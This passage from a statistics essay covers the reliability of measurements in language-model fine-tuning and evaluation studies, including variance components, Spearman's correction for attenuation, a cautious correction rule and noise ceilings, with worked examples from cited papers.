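Cronbach and colleagues suggested in 1972 replacing a negative variance estimate with zero in later calculations. Researchers still do this. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), which analysed 14,400 automated essay scores, set negative components to zero before calculating its coefficients. The practice makes sense for planning, because a negative component would imply that an extra source of error improves the measurement. But the published table should still show the negative number, as it should for a negative reliability.

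An estimate of zero from a small pilot is weak evidence that dataset versions don't matter. Shavelson and Webb add that a negative estimate can mean the statistical model is wrong, for example because it treats related runs as independent. They favour Bayesian methods, which allow only variances of zero or more and give a range of plausible values. That range is more informative than a single estimate of zero, but with few levels it depends heavily on the starting assumptions.

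### Two or three base models

Most fine-tuning studies can afford only a few base models, and a variance from two or three models is as imprecise as one from two or three seeds. If one could observe the models' average effects without any other noise, the 95% interval for their variance would be:

| Number of models | Interval, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 to 1,018 |
| 3 | 0.27 to 39.5 |
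| 8 | 0.44 to 4.1 |

Simulations by Smith, which Shavelson and Webb review, similarly suggested that a facet needs at least eight levels for stable estimates. Kishore's simulated data had three models, and the interval for the model variance component ran from 0.020 to 4.136 around an estimate of 0.077.

Rankings are less affected because they depend on the interaction rather than the models' average levels. Kishore's estimate of the response × model component was 0.154, with an interval of 0.126 to 0.191. The interval was narrow because each of the 120 rated responses gave separate evidence of how much the models disagreed. Similarly, a fine-tuning study with 50 traits and three base models could estimate the trait × model component fairly well but would provide almost no information about the model component.

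However, the narrow interval is right only if other models would disagree with one another about as much as these three do, and measuring more traits can't show whether they would.

When a study has few units as well as few levels, even the ranking of the units is uncertain. *Safety Under Scaffolding* treated its five models as the units and tested them with four scaffolds on four benchmarks. The relative coefficient was 0.251, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.879, which is too wide to show whether the ranking is reliable. About 59% of the variance came from the model × benchmark interaction, so the safest model on one benchmark was often not the safest on another. The projected coefficient for eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks was 0.51, but the projection uses the same imprecise variance components.

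### Fixed, random or related models

If a claim is about a specific base model, the trait × model component counts as signal rather than error. For three dataset versions on one model, this raises the relative coefficient from 0.59 to 50 / 67.4 = 0.74, and five runs are enough to exceed 0.80.

Under Shavelson and Webb's idea of exchangeability, a facet can count as random if the levels that the researcher used could have been swapped for others they didn't use. Base models that meet this condition can count as random, even though no researcher draws them from a list of all models. Exchangeability answers an objection that Loevinger raised about test questions in 1965. She wrote that experts nearly always choose the questions, and that nobody could catalogue the population that a random sample would have to come from.

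This test is useful for base models. A researcher who chose one open model with 8 billion parameters might just as well have chosen another of similar size and age, but not a much larger commercial model with a different training history. A random model term can therefore support generalising to similar open models, but not to the commercial one, however large the coefficient.

Shared ancestry causes a more serious problem. Models from one developer often share training data, and some descend from the same checkpoint. Suppose two base models' trait × model terms have a correlation of 0.8. The analysis can't separate what the two models share from a general effect of the trait, so it counts 8 of the 10 units of trait × model variance as signal. With three dataset versions run on both models, the researcher would calculate a coefficient of 0.78, but the coefficient for models in general is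 only 0.65, lower than the 0.70 that two unrelated models would give.

Liu and colleagues' matrices cover four base models from only two families, Olmo 3 and Qwen 3. Similar results across the four are therefore better evidence about those families than about language models in general.

Yang and Park varied only the pretraining seed and found that models with the same architecture and data can still differ a lot. They studied small models on an artificial geography task, so it is unclear whether large models depend as much on the pretraining seed. Developers usually release a base model from a single pretraining run, so researchers who fine-tune it repeatedly can't measure what another pretraining run would have changed.

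### Applications to language models in 2026

Several papers from 2026 apply the theory to language models, mostly to models that rate text or answer questions. Kishore's tutorial (November) covers ratings of how appropriate a written request is. It uses three language models as raters, four wordings of the instructions and five repeated runs, where a "run" means asking a finished model again. The components, as shares of the total variance, were:

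| Source | Share |
|---|---|
| Responses (the signal) | 67.5% |
| Response × model | 9.5% |
| Repeated runs and residual | 6.7% |
| Models | 4.8% |
| Response × prompt × model | 4.5% |
| Prompts | 3.3% |
| Response × prompt | 3.2% |
| Prompt × model | 0.5% |

Repeated runs of one model with one wording agreed closely, with a typical reliability of 0.93. When other models and wordings also counted as acceptable, a single rating had a relative coefficient of only 0.74 and an absolute coefficient of 0.67. Five runs of the same setup raised the relative coefficient to 0.78, while four ratings from two models with two wordings each raised it to 0.88.

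Kishore simulated all the data, so these components don't measure how much real language models disagree. The tutorial does show a risk that would also apply to real data. Kishore made the simulated models favour longer responses, and the analysis counted that shared bias as part of the signal. Only a comparison with simulated human ratings revealed it.

Hardy and Kim (*Knowledge without Wisdom*, March 2026) asked 16 language models to rate transcripts of primary school maths lessons on seven aspects of teaching, using several kinds of prompt. They compared the ratings with how much the teachers' pupils had learned, and split the squared error of the ratings by source. The choice of model accounted for 7% of the variance in error and the choice of prompt for 2%. Combinations of factors accounted for much more, with 19% from model × aspect × transcript and 14% from model × prompt × transcript.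 The residual accounted for another 24%.

Hardy and Kim conclude that changing the model or the prompt is unlikely to fix the errors reliably. The evidence is stronger for models than for prompts. The 95% interval is 2% to 18% for the model's share and 0% to 58% for the prompt's share, so prompts could be the largest source. They also found that the models' ratings agreed more with one another than with human experts' ratings, and they attribute the shared errors largely to similar pretraining. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by varying pretraining. If it is right, adding more similarly pretrained models would make an average more stable but not more accurate.

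In *Hidden Measurement Error*, the source of the noise depended on the task. For the average score on the safety benchmark, the choice of judge contributed 43.8% of the variance and disagreements between judges about particular items another 16.7%, while prompt wording contributed less than 0.5%. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge, differences between questions within a subject contributed 72.2%. A researcher who used the safety results to plan an MMLU evaluation would therefore spend money reducing the wrong source of noise.

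*The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, September 2026) shows how much the number of repeats needed can depend on the units being compared. It studies which brands language models recommend and how many they mention in an answer. For 250 different questions put to three models, 83.8% of the variance lay between combinations of model and question, and 16.2% between repeated answers. A single answer had a coefficient of 0.84, and the average of five had 0.96. But for five versions of one question about gifts, all put to Gemini, the coefficient for the average of five answers was only 0.27, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.52. The five versions produced such similar numbers of brands that there was little difference between them to measure.

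An earlier version of the paper had recommended fixed numbers of repeats. Żatuchin withdrew them after finding that they rested on synthetic data, and now recommends running a pilot and calculating

repeats = 4 × variance between repeats / variance between units.

The multiplier of four comes from setting the coefficient to 0.80, which requires the signal to be four times the remaining error. For a coefficient of 0.90, the multiplier is nine. In a preregistered check on three independent datasets, the predictions held in 37 of 39 cases. The rule has limits, though. For the gift question, the pilot suggested 56 repeats, but the data were compatible with anything from 19 repeats to no finite number being enough.

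The reliability of a blood pressure reading also depends on where it is taken. In a 1988 study that Brennan reanalyses, a single systolic reading had an absolute coefficient of 0.84 in a laboratory and 0.38 at home. People differed from each other by similar amounts in both places, but repeated readings varied ten times as much at home. Similarly, if seeds matter more near the onset of misalignment than later in training, the number of seeds that is enough for one recipe could easily be too small for another.

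For fine-tuning, Żatuchin's rule is also limited because it assumes that each repeat samples every source of error afresh. In the illustrative example, if the researcher counted only the seed component as noise, the rule would give 4 × 30 / 40 = 3 seeds. But three seeds on one dataset give a reliability of 0.50 for a claim about the trait in general.

None of these four applications repeats a fine-tuning run. They repeat measurements on already trained models, using new answers, wordings or judges. A researcher who used their variance components to plan a fine-tuning study would have no estimate for seeds or dataset versions, which together make up 50 of the 61.5 units of error in the illustrative single-run design. Yang and Park did repeat the fine-tuning, but they split the variance only into a part between pretrained models and a remainder, with no separate terms for datasets or prompts.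 Kishore also cites a 2026 paper by Li and Lee that uses generalizability theory to evaluate fine-tuned models that write test questions.

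## Correcting a correlation for noise, and when to leave it uncorrected

Noise in the measured effects pulls a predictor's correlation with them towards zero, which statisticians call attenuation. A researcher who knows how reliable the measurements are can use Spearman's 1904 formula to estimate what the correlation would be without noise. This disattenuated correlation sometimes shows that a weak-looking predictor is a good one. However, it can also exceed 1, which is impossible for a real correlation, and some kinds of noise make it less accurate than the uncorrected one.

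### Deriving Spearman's formula

Suppose each unit, for example a training set, has a predictor score *X* and a measured effect *Y*. Both consist of a true value and an error, so *X* = *x* + *e* and *Y* = *y* + *f*. The covariance of *X* and *Y*, which is the average product of their deviations from their means, then has four parts:

cov(*X*, *Y*) = cov(*x*, *y*) + cov(*x*, *f*) + cov(*e*, *y*) + cov(*e*, *f*).

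The first part involves only the true values. The second and third are zero if the errors average to zero for every unit, whatever its true value. The fourth is zero if the errors in the predictor are uncorrelated with the errors in the effects. Under these two assumptions, noise does not change the covariance.

Noise does enlarge the two standard deviations by which one divides the covariance to get a correlation. Since reliability (ρ) is a ratio of variances, the standard deviation of *x* is √ρX times that of *X*, and likewise for *y* and *Y*. Therefore

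observed correlation = true correlation × √(ρX × ρY),

and rearranging this gives Spearman's formula:

true correlation = observed correlation / √(ρX × ρY).

Adding more units doesn't reduce attenuation, as Udny Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* points out in its derivation. A correlation over 10,000 noisy training sets would be very precise but still too low.

The third assumption is that the reliabilities describe the same measurements as the correlation, with the same number of replicates and the same sources of noise. A mismatch can push the corrected correlation above 1. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which compares two measures across text-annotation tasks, estimates reliability by splitting the data in half. Without the Spearman–Brown step, 42% of resamples for one task gave a corrected value above 1.

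A similar mistake is possible when the same judges score every unit, because their strictness then doesn't affect the correlation. In Shrout and Fleiss's example, the reliability is 0.17 if strictness counts as noise, and correcting with it would multiply the correlation by 2.4. The right reliability to use here is 0.71, which would multiply the correlation by only 1.2.

The formula is exact for Pearson correlations but approximate for Spearman rank correlations. In the four-value example near the start, dividing by √0.71 raises the perfect predictor's Pearson correlation from 0.85 to 1.00, but its Spearman correlation from 0.80 to only 0.95.

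### Two corrections of 0.45

Suppose a predictor has an observed correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects, and its own reliability is 0.9. If the effects have a reliability of 0.6, the corrected correlation is

0.45 / √(0.9 × 0.6) = 0.61.

If their reliability is 0.15, it is

0.45 / √(0.9 × 0.15) = 1.22.

The second result means the three inputs are inconsistent. With those reliabilities, even a true correlation of 1 should produce an observed correlation of only 0.37. But with 50 units, a correlation of 0.45 has a standard error of about 0.11, so chance could easily explain the gap. The reliability estimate of 0.15 could also be too low by chance, or the predictor and the effects could share errors.

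When reliability is low, a corrected correlation can exceed 1 even if the measurement model is right. In simulations by Li and Ni in which every assumption of the formula held, the corrected value exceeded 1 in magnitude more than 60% of the time when both reliabilities were 0.1. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026), a study of how small language models represent true and false statements, interprets a corrected value above 1 as a sign that the measurement model is wrong, which goes too far when reliability is low.

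The right correction depends on what the correlation is for. Correcting for noise in both the predictor and the effects estimates how strongly the two underlying quantities are related. Someone who plans to use the predictor as it is needs to know how well its noisy scores match the true effects, and should divide only by the square root of the effects' reliability. In the first example, this gives 0.45 / √0.6 = 0.58.

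*Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection* (2026) uses this one-sided correction when it compares scores computed from people's language with clinical questionnaires. It corrects only for noise in the questionnaires, which have established reliabilities, because the reliability of the computed scores was uncertain and dividing by it could have inflated the correlation.

### When the estimated reliability is close to zero

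Li and Ni tested the two-sided formula on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photos with about 500 training photos each. They trained an image classifier with several seeds and gave each photo two difficulty scores. One measures how wrong the classifier is about the photo early in training, and the other measures how much its confidence in the right answer fluctuates during training. Within each class, they averaged each score over two seeds, calculated the correlation between the averages, and corrected it with the formula.

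The corrected value exceeded 1 in magnitude in 70 of the 100 classes, and the largest was about 24,000. That number has no meaning of its own, because the formula fails when the product of the reliabilities is zero or negative, and Li and Ni replaced any product below one billionth with one billionth. The same two seeds supplied both the correlation and the reliabilities, so using separate seeds might solve the problem.

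Li and Ni prove that they don't. Even with separate seeds, and counting only the cases in which both estimated reliabilities are positive, the mean squared error of the corrected value is infinite. (The mean squared error is the average squared distance from the true correlation.)

To see why, suppose that the predictor has no noise, so only the reliability of the effects matters. The squared corrected correlation is then the squared observed correlation divided by the estimated reliability. If the estimate falls between 0.01 and 0.02, the division multiplies the squared correlation by 50 to 100. An estimate between 0.005 and 0.01 is about half as likely, because the range is half as wide, but it multiplies the squared correlation by 100 to 200. Both ranges therefore add about the same amount to the average. So does the range from 0.0025 to 0.005, and each further halving. There are infinitely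 many such ranges, so the average is infinite.

Using separate seeds keeps chance error in the correlation unrelated to chance error in the reliability, but the estimated reliability can still fall just above zero. The proof requires only that an estimate falls in any small range just above zero with probability at least proportional to the range's width, so the noise doesn't have to be normally distributed.

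The formula can still be useful in some studies even though its average error is infinite. For any fixed reliability above zero, the chance that the estimated reliability is near zero falls exponentially as the number of units grows. The risk is greatest when reliability is low and there are few units, as in many fine-tuning studies.

Some common precautions don't solve the problem either. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares correlations between questionnaire scales in people and in language models, limits corrected values to between −1 and 1, but its corrected results for short subscales still depended on the minimum reliability a subscale needed for inclusion. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) flags or discards splits of the data that give a zero or negative reliability. This avoids taking the square root of a negative number,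 but a reliability of 0.001 still passes, and dividing by its square root multiplies the correlation by about 32.

Li and Ni simulated several such precautions with 50 units, three replicates per unit, a true correlation of 0.4 and a reliability of 0.2 for each three-replicate average.

| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Leave the correlation uncorrected | 0.12 |
| Correct it and cut the result off at ±1 | 0.52 |
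| Raise any reliability below 0.1 to 0.1, then correct and cut off | 0.36 |
| Correct only if both reliabilities are positive | 0.27 |

Every correction in the table is worse than doing nothing.

### Li and Ni's rule

Li and Ni propose correcting only when both reliabilities are clearly above zero, and then correcting cautiously. For 50 units with three replicates each, the procedure is:

1. For each measurement, divide the mean square between units by the mean square within units. If the reliability were zero, this ratio would exceed 1.36 only 10% of the time.
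2. If either ratio is 1.36 or lower, report the correlation uncorrected and mark it "declined".
3. If both ratios are higher, calculate an upper confidence bound for each reliability, 1 − (1 − estimate) / 1.39. In 90% of studies, this bound is at or above the true reliability.
4. Check whether the noise depends on the score by calculating the rank correlation between the units' means and their variances across replicates. If it is beyond ±0.5, calculate a second upper bound by resampling the units, and use the larger bound.
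5. If the correlation averages a different number of replicates from the reliability estimate, convert the bounds with the Spearman–Brown formula.
6. Divide the correlation by the square root of the product of the two bounds, and cut the result off at ±1.

The higher the assumed reliability, the smaller the correction, so a researcher who uses upper bounds on reliability is more likely to correct too little than too much.

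In the first case, the reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 correspond to ratios of 10 and 2.5, so both pass. Correcting with their upper bounds, 0.93 and 0.71, gives a correlation of 0.55 instead of 0.61. In the second case, the reliability of 0.15 corresponds to a ratio of 1.18, which is too low to pass, so the researcher reports the uncorrected 0.45. With this design, an estimated reliability has to exceed 0.26 to pass, and the correction can multiply the correlation by at most 2.12.

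The thresholds become less strict as the number of units grows. With 500 units, a reliability of 0.15 would pass, and the rule would correct 0.45 to 0.98, which is possible but which few researchers would believe without further evidence. The corrected values for the photo classes are similarly doubtful. With a looser 25% test, the rule left only three of these classes uncorrected, so at least 67 of the 70 classes with impossible values passed. In those classes, either the larger bounds brought the result below 1 or the rule capped it at 1.

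With very few units, the rule barely changes the correlation. In the earlier example of six training sets with three seeds each, the three-seed averages had a reliability of 0.83. If a noise-free predictor correlated at 0.45 with those averages, Spearman's formula would raise the correlation to 0.49. The upper bound for the reliability is 0.95, so the cautious correction would raise it only to 0.46.

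### How well the rule works

The next table gives mean squared errors from Li and Ni's simulations. The first row repeats the situation in the previous table, and each of the other rows changes one thing from the first. The "simulated floor" is a competing method that generates artificial datasets resembling the real one and picks the minimum reliability that works best on them.

| Situation | No correction | Li and Ni's rule | Simulated floor | Rule declined |
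|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 units, reliability 0.2, true correlation 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 87% |
| True correlation 0 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 87% |
| True correlation 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 86% |
| Reliabilities 0.3 and 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 42% |
| 20 units | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 94% |
| 500 units | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 12% |

In the first row, the rule is about as accurate as no correction because it usually makes none. The uncorrected value is still inaccurate, because with reliabilities of 0.2, a true correlation of 0.4 shrinks to about 0.08. This gap accounts for most of the error of 0.12. The mark "declined" means that the true correlation could be much higher, but the data aren't enough to estimate how much.

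With 500 units, the rule cut the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048, but the typical error was still about 0.22 (√0.048), more than half the true correlation of 0.4.

When the true correlation was 0.8, the simulated floor did clearly better than the rule. A stronger correction reduces error when the true correlation is high but increases it when the true correlation is low, and the researcher doesn't know the true correlation. When it was zero, the simulated floor had an error of 0.19, compared with 0.02 for no correction.

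The test provides most of the protection at low reliability. With 20 units and reliabilities of 0.1, removing the test raised the error from 0.185 to 0.471. With 500 units and reliabilities of 0.2, removing it did no harm, but replacing the upper bounds with the plain estimates raised the error from 0.046 to 0.063.

The test's 10% error rate and the bounds' 90% coverage both assume that the true values and the noise are normally distributed, that the noise is equally large for every unit, and that every unit has the same number of replicates. Under these assumptions, there is at least an 80% chance that the corrected correlation is no larger in magnitude than it would be with the true reliabilities. An uncorrected correlation always meets that standard, so the guarantee limits overcorrection but doesn't ensure that the corrected value is accurate.

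In simulations, noise with frequent extreme values hardly affected the rule's accuracy. Noise that grows strongly with the score lowers the coverage of the bounds, so the rule includes step 4. Li and Ni didn't measure how accurate the corrected values are when that step applies. Their real data came from image classifiers, and nobody has yet shown how the rule performs on fine-tuned language models.

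The rule gives a single value without an interval. Li and Ni also tried Fieller's interval, which is designed for ratios, and it contained the true correlation at least as often as intended. But at a reliability of 0.2 its average width was about 1.9, nearly as wide as the whole range from −1 to 1.

### Errors that the predictor and the effects share

All of this assumes that the last part of the covariance, cov(*e*, *f*), is zero. If the errors have a correlation of *c*, the observed correlation is

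true correlation × √(ρX × ρY) + *c* × √((1 − ρX)(1 − ρY)).

Spearman's formula divides the whole observed correlation by √(ρX × ρY), which restores the part due to true signal but also enlarges the part due to correlated errors. If both reliabilities (ρX and ρY) are 2/3 and the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the correlated errors add 0.10 to the observed correlation and 0.15 to the corrected one. Li and Ni found the same 0.15 excess in a simulation with these values. This excess halves each time the number of seeds doubles, because averaging over more seeds reduces the error.

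Errors shared between replicates of one measurement, such as those from a single baseline, cause the opposite mistake by raising the estimated reliability, which makes the correction too small. *The Importance of the Assumption of Uncorrelated Errors in Psychometric Theory* (2014) points out that the Spearman–Brown formula, like the correction for attenuation, assumes uncorrelated errors. A study could have both problems, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

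In the image classifiers, the errors of the two difficulty scores correlated at 0.28 when both scores came from the same training run. Li and Ni therefore took one score from seed 2 and the other from seed 3, and estimated the reliabilities from seeds 0 and 1. Over all 50,000 photos, the observed correlation was 0.64, and correcting it with their rule gave 0.88.

For comparison, they averaged both scores over the same two seeds and applied the rule again, which gave 0.94. With the reliabilities they measured, the formula for shared errors predicts an inflation of about 0.05, close to the 0.06 difference between 0.94 and 0.88. But values corrected with Spearman's formula also ranged from 0.89 to 0.98 depending on how they assigned the four seeds, so part of the difference could be due to chance. The true correlation is unknown, so the agreement between methods is the only check on 0.88.

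A predictor of fine-tuning effects can have the same problem. Suppose it uses the model's activations early in training to forecast the model's behaviour at the end of the same run. Both depend on the seed. The shared seed helps to forecast that run, but it inflates the estimate of how well the predictor captures the dataset's effect. To estimate that, the researcher should take the early activations from one seed and the final behaviour from another.

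**Matched seeds.** Two separately trained models can share errors. Vicidomini compared fourteen models using samples of factual statements chosen by a seed, so models with the same seed were tested on the same statements. Sharing a seed raised the agreement between Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-3B by 0.035, with a standard error of 0.016. Vicidomini therefore uses comparisons between different seeds for the main results.

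If the same judge model scores the evaluation and selects the replies used to build a predictor, a preference for long replies could raise some scores and also influence the predictor. New seeds don't help, because the judge's preference stays the same in every run. Using a different judge for each task helps if their preferences differ, but Hardy and Kim's results suggest that even judges from different developers may share much of their error. Human ratings of a sample of replies would give a better check.

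Some predictors use the original model's starting score, for example on the theory that values with low adherence have more room to rise. The measured effect is the final score minus that same starting score. If the starting score is too low by chance, the predictor is too low and the measured effect is too high.

Using the same noisy starting scores in both the predictor and the measured change can create a false correlation. Suppose training changes no behaviour at all, and the scores before and after training each have a reliability of 0.8. The starting scores and the measured changes will still have a correlation of about −0.32. This correlation disappears if the researcher uses one batch of the original model's replies for the predictor and another to measure the change.

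Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, found a large bias of this kind. They put meaningless text in front of exam questions to test whether accuracy changed more on questions where the model was initially uncertain. In the raw data, the correlation between initial uncertainty and the squared change in each question's accuracy was 0.66.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang had used the same baseline replies, generated without the added text, to calculate both the model's uncertainty and the effect of the added text. Suppose a model normally answers a question correctly 95% of the time but happens to get only 16 of 20 baseline replies right. The model then appears uncertain, and its return to 95% looks like an effect of the added text. When they used separate baseline replies for the two quantities, the correlation fell to 0.21.

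They then estimated that noise would reduce even a perfect correlation to about 0.43, so 0.21 corresponds to a true correlation of roughly 0.5. The order of the two steps matters because dividing 0.66 by any reliability would have moved it further from the true value.

### Cells in the same row or column

The cells of a generalization matrix aren't independent, because cells in the same row share a trained model and cells in the same column share a starting measurement. The predictions are related too, since each value's vector is used to compute every similarity in a row or column.

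If the 3,185 off-diagonal cells in Liu and colleagues' 49-by-66 matrix were independent, a correlation of 0.45 would have a standard error of about 0.014. If each row provided only as much information as one independent cell, the standard error would be about 0.115. The correct standard error depends on how strongly the cells are correlated with each other.

Ignoring this also makes the test in Li and Ni's rule easier to pass. With two seeds, an estimated reliability of about 0.04 would pass if there were 3,185 independent cells, but about 0.31 would be needed if there were only 49 independent units.

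A better approach is to resample the matrix in a way that keeps its structure:

1. Draw 49 rows at random from the 49 trained values, allowing repeats, and keep each row whole.
2. Draw 66 columns in the same way.
3. Remove any cell that pairs a value with itself.
4. Recalculate the correlation and the reliabilities from the remaining cells.
5. Repeat this about 1,000 times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the correlations.

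Resampling only the rows would show how much the result depends on which values the researcher trained on, but not on which values they evaluated. Resampling single cells would break up the rows and columns and make the range far too narrow. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang follow the same principle by resampling whole exam questions and keeping all the replies to each.

The corrected value needs the same treatment, so the researcher should repeat the whole correction, including the reliability estimates, in every resample and report how often the result exceeds 1 or fails the test. In one version of their rule, Li and Ni compute both the test and the upper bounds from resampled units. Resampling whole rows and columns would adapt this version to a matrix, but they tested it only on independent units.

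Researchers can test whether any relationship exists by shuffling labels instead of correcting the correlation for noise. Vicidomini recorded how similarly each model represents truth for every pair of 33 kinds of fact, such as citizenship or official language. That gives 528 pairs per model, but they are not independent, because each kind of fact appears in 32 of them. Vicidomini therefore tested whether two models agree with a Mantel test, which repeatedly shuffles the 33 labels in one model's table, moving whole rows and columns together, and recalculates the correlation. If the real correlation is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. For a generalization matrix, a researcher could shuffle the values' vectors before calculating the similarities.

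### Using the formula in reverse

A researcher can also use the formula to show that noise is not the reason for a low correlation, by assuming a true correlation and calculating how large it would appear after attenuation.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang asked whether meaningless text affects the same questions in different models. They tested eight models and measured each change in accuracy from 20 replies without the text and 20 with it. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, the average correlation of these changes between models was 0.00, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.02.

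Twenty replies give only a rough measure of accuracy, so noise might have hidden a real relationship. To check, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang split each model's replies in half and correlated the changes in the two halves. After the Spearman–Brown correction, every model had a reliability of at least 0.75. Noise would therefore reduce a true correlation to no less than 0.75 of its size, so a true 0.30 would appear as 0.22 or more. Dividing the limits of the interval by 0.75 suggests that the true average is within about 0.03 of zero and that different models react on different questions.

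The argument is weaker on some of their other exams. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the split-half correlations for two of the models were only 0.23 and 0.26, which correspond to reliabilities of 0.37 and 0.41. A true correlation of 0.30 between these two models would appear as about 0.12.

Similar reasoning applies to Liu and colleagues' text-embedding predictor, which scored 0.05 on the matrix where their activation-based predictor scored 0.45. Since no true correlation exceeds 1, the square root of the matrix's reliability should be at least 0.45, barring luck and shared errors. So the embedding predictor's correlation with the true effects is at most about 0.05 / 0.45 = 0.11. Noise alone can't explain its low score, even though nobody has measured the matrix's reliability.

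### Before trusting a corrected value

A corrected correlation estimates what a better measurement would show. Schumacker, citing a 1996 paper by Muchinsky, warns in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* that correcting a correlation doesn't improve the measurements or their power to predict anything, and that corrected correlations can't be compared directly with uncorrected ones. For example, a corrected correlation of 0.61 doesn't show that a predictor is better than one with an uncorrected correlation of 0.55.

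Muchinsky also advises against using corrected correlations in significance tests. Dividing a correlation by 0.73 divides its standard error by 0.73 too, and uncertainty in the reliabilities increases that error further, so the correction adds no evidence that a relationship exists.

A researcher, or a reader of someone else's study, can check the following:

- **Claim:** Did the researcher decide which facets count as noise before seeing the result?
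- **Match:** Do the reliabilities refer to the same number of replicates and the same sources of noise as the correlation?
- **Sides:** Does the correction cover both the predictor and the effects, or only the effects, and does the conclusion fit that choice?
- **Shared errors:** Do the predictor and the effects come from separate seeds, baseline replies and judges? If not, how large is the correlation between their errors?
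- **Distance from zero:** Are both reliabilities clearly above zero when whole rows and columns are resampled?
- **Caution:** Does the conclusion survive if upper confidence bounds replace the estimated reliabilities?
- **Uncertainty:** Does the interval come from repeating the entire calculation, including the reliabilities?
- **Reporting:** Do the raw correlation and both reliabilities appear next to the corrected value?

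If the reliabilities are too uncertain or the errors too strongly correlated to pass these checks, the raw correlation is the figure to report, along with the reason for not correcting it.

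## Setting the ceiling a predictor is judged against

Correcting a correlation replaces the score with an estimate of what it would have been without noise. A researcher can also leave the score alone and work out how high it could have gone. That limit is the noise ceiling, the highest correlation with a noisy target that one could expect from a noise-free, perfectly informed predictor. (The ceiling of 0.89 that Liu and colleagues report is a different limit, which comes from the symmetry of their similarity measure.)

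### The highest correlation a noisy target allows

Spearman's formula gives the ceiling directly. A noise-free predictor has a reliability of 1, so

expected correlation = true correlation × √R,

where R is the reliability of the measured effects. Since the true correlation is at most 1, √R is the most one can expect. In the four-value example near the start, R was 0.71 and the perfect predictor scored √0.71, or 0.85.

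A predictor can still score above the ceiling, either by chance when there are few units or because it shares errors with the target.

Squaring turns the ceiling into a statement about variance. A predictor with a correlation of ρ accounts for a share ρ² of the variance in the measured effects. Only a share R of that variance is real, so the predictor captures ρ²/R of what anyone could explain. For a score of 0.45:

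| Reliability R | Ceiling √R | Score / ceiling | Share of explainable variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

The last column is the square of the one before it, so "58% of the ceiling" and "34% of the explainable variance" describe the same result. A paper has to state which measure it reports.

Researchers also often mistake R itself for the ceiling, as van Bree and colleagues pointed out in a 2025 paper cited in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026). With a reliability of 0.6, this mistake puts the ceiling at 0.60 instead of 0.77, so a score of 0.45 looks much closer to the ceiling than it is.

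### When the predictor is noisy too

Some predictors vary each time someone builds them, for example because they are trained models themselves. If the predictor's reliability is RX and the target's is RY, the measured correlation shrinks to √(RX × RY) even when the true correlation is 1.

Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) calculated both ceilings in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*. They took 25 people's ratings of how real 1,367 AI-generated images looked, and trained image models to predict the average rating. Ratings from two halves of the group correlated at 0.50, which the Spearman–Brown formula converts to a reliability of 0.67 for all 25 raters. The ceiling for a noise-free predictor is therefore √0.67, or 0.82. They trained each of six kinds of model ten times, and predictions from different trainings of the same kind correlated at 0.81 to 0.91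 on average. This variation between trainings lowers the ceiling for a single trained model to between 0.74 and 0.78.

The best two kinds of model scored 0.62 and 0.63, which is about 80% of the lower ceiling and 76% of the higher one. The higher ceiling is the fairer standard, because anyone who uses a single trained model also gets that model's noise. The lower one helps show how much averaging over seeds could improve the score. Here, averaging would raise 0.63 to about 0.66, so most of the gap has some other cause.

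A predictor can be reliable but inaccurate. ResNet152 gave nearly the same predictions every time (0.91) but had the largest errors of the six models. A good score also doesn't show which property a predictor is tracking. Ratings of authenticity and image quality had a correlation of 0.84, and two of the models did well mainly by tracking quality.

### Beating the other half of the data

Researchers often split their data in half and treat the correlation between the halves as the limit on how well a predictor can do. Predictors sometimes exceed this limit, which doesn't necessarily mean the analysis is wrong.

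A predictor can correlate more strongly with half of the real respondents than the other half does. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (Bafna, MacComas and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 answered a Baltimore survey in place of 1,271 residents before the real survey took place. The researchers then checked whether the simulated answers ranked the new questions as the real answers did, for instance by how far conservatives and liberals differ. On that ranking, two random halves of the real respondents had a correlation of only 0.35, while a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on an earlier survey had a correlation of 0.47 with a half.

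The halves agree so poorly because both contain sampling noise. When a noise-free predictor meets one half, only that half's noise counts. The correlation between halves, *r*, is the reliability of one half, so the ceiling for predicting a half is √*r*, here 0.59. The ceiling for predicting the full sample is higher still, because the full sample is less noisy:

√(2*r* / (1 + *r*)) = √0.52 = 0.72.

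The next table applies this formula to three of the rankings. The scores are for GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning, compared with the full sample.

| Groups compared | Correlation between halves | Ceiling for the full sample | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City and county residents | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Full-time employed and unemployed | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Conservatives and liberals | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

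Bafna and colleagues label the correlation between halves as the ceiling in their main results, although their appendix gives the correct formula. For employment, GPT-4.1 captured about 46% of the explainable variance, but that label makes it look as if the model had no room to improve. All of these ceilings are rough because they are based on 21 questions.

### Which maths problems will training fix?

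Duan's study of 18 training runs comes closest so far to a full noise-ceiling analysis of how training changes language models. The study tries to predict how much a model improves on each competition maths problem that it rarely solved before, using quantities that can be measured before training.

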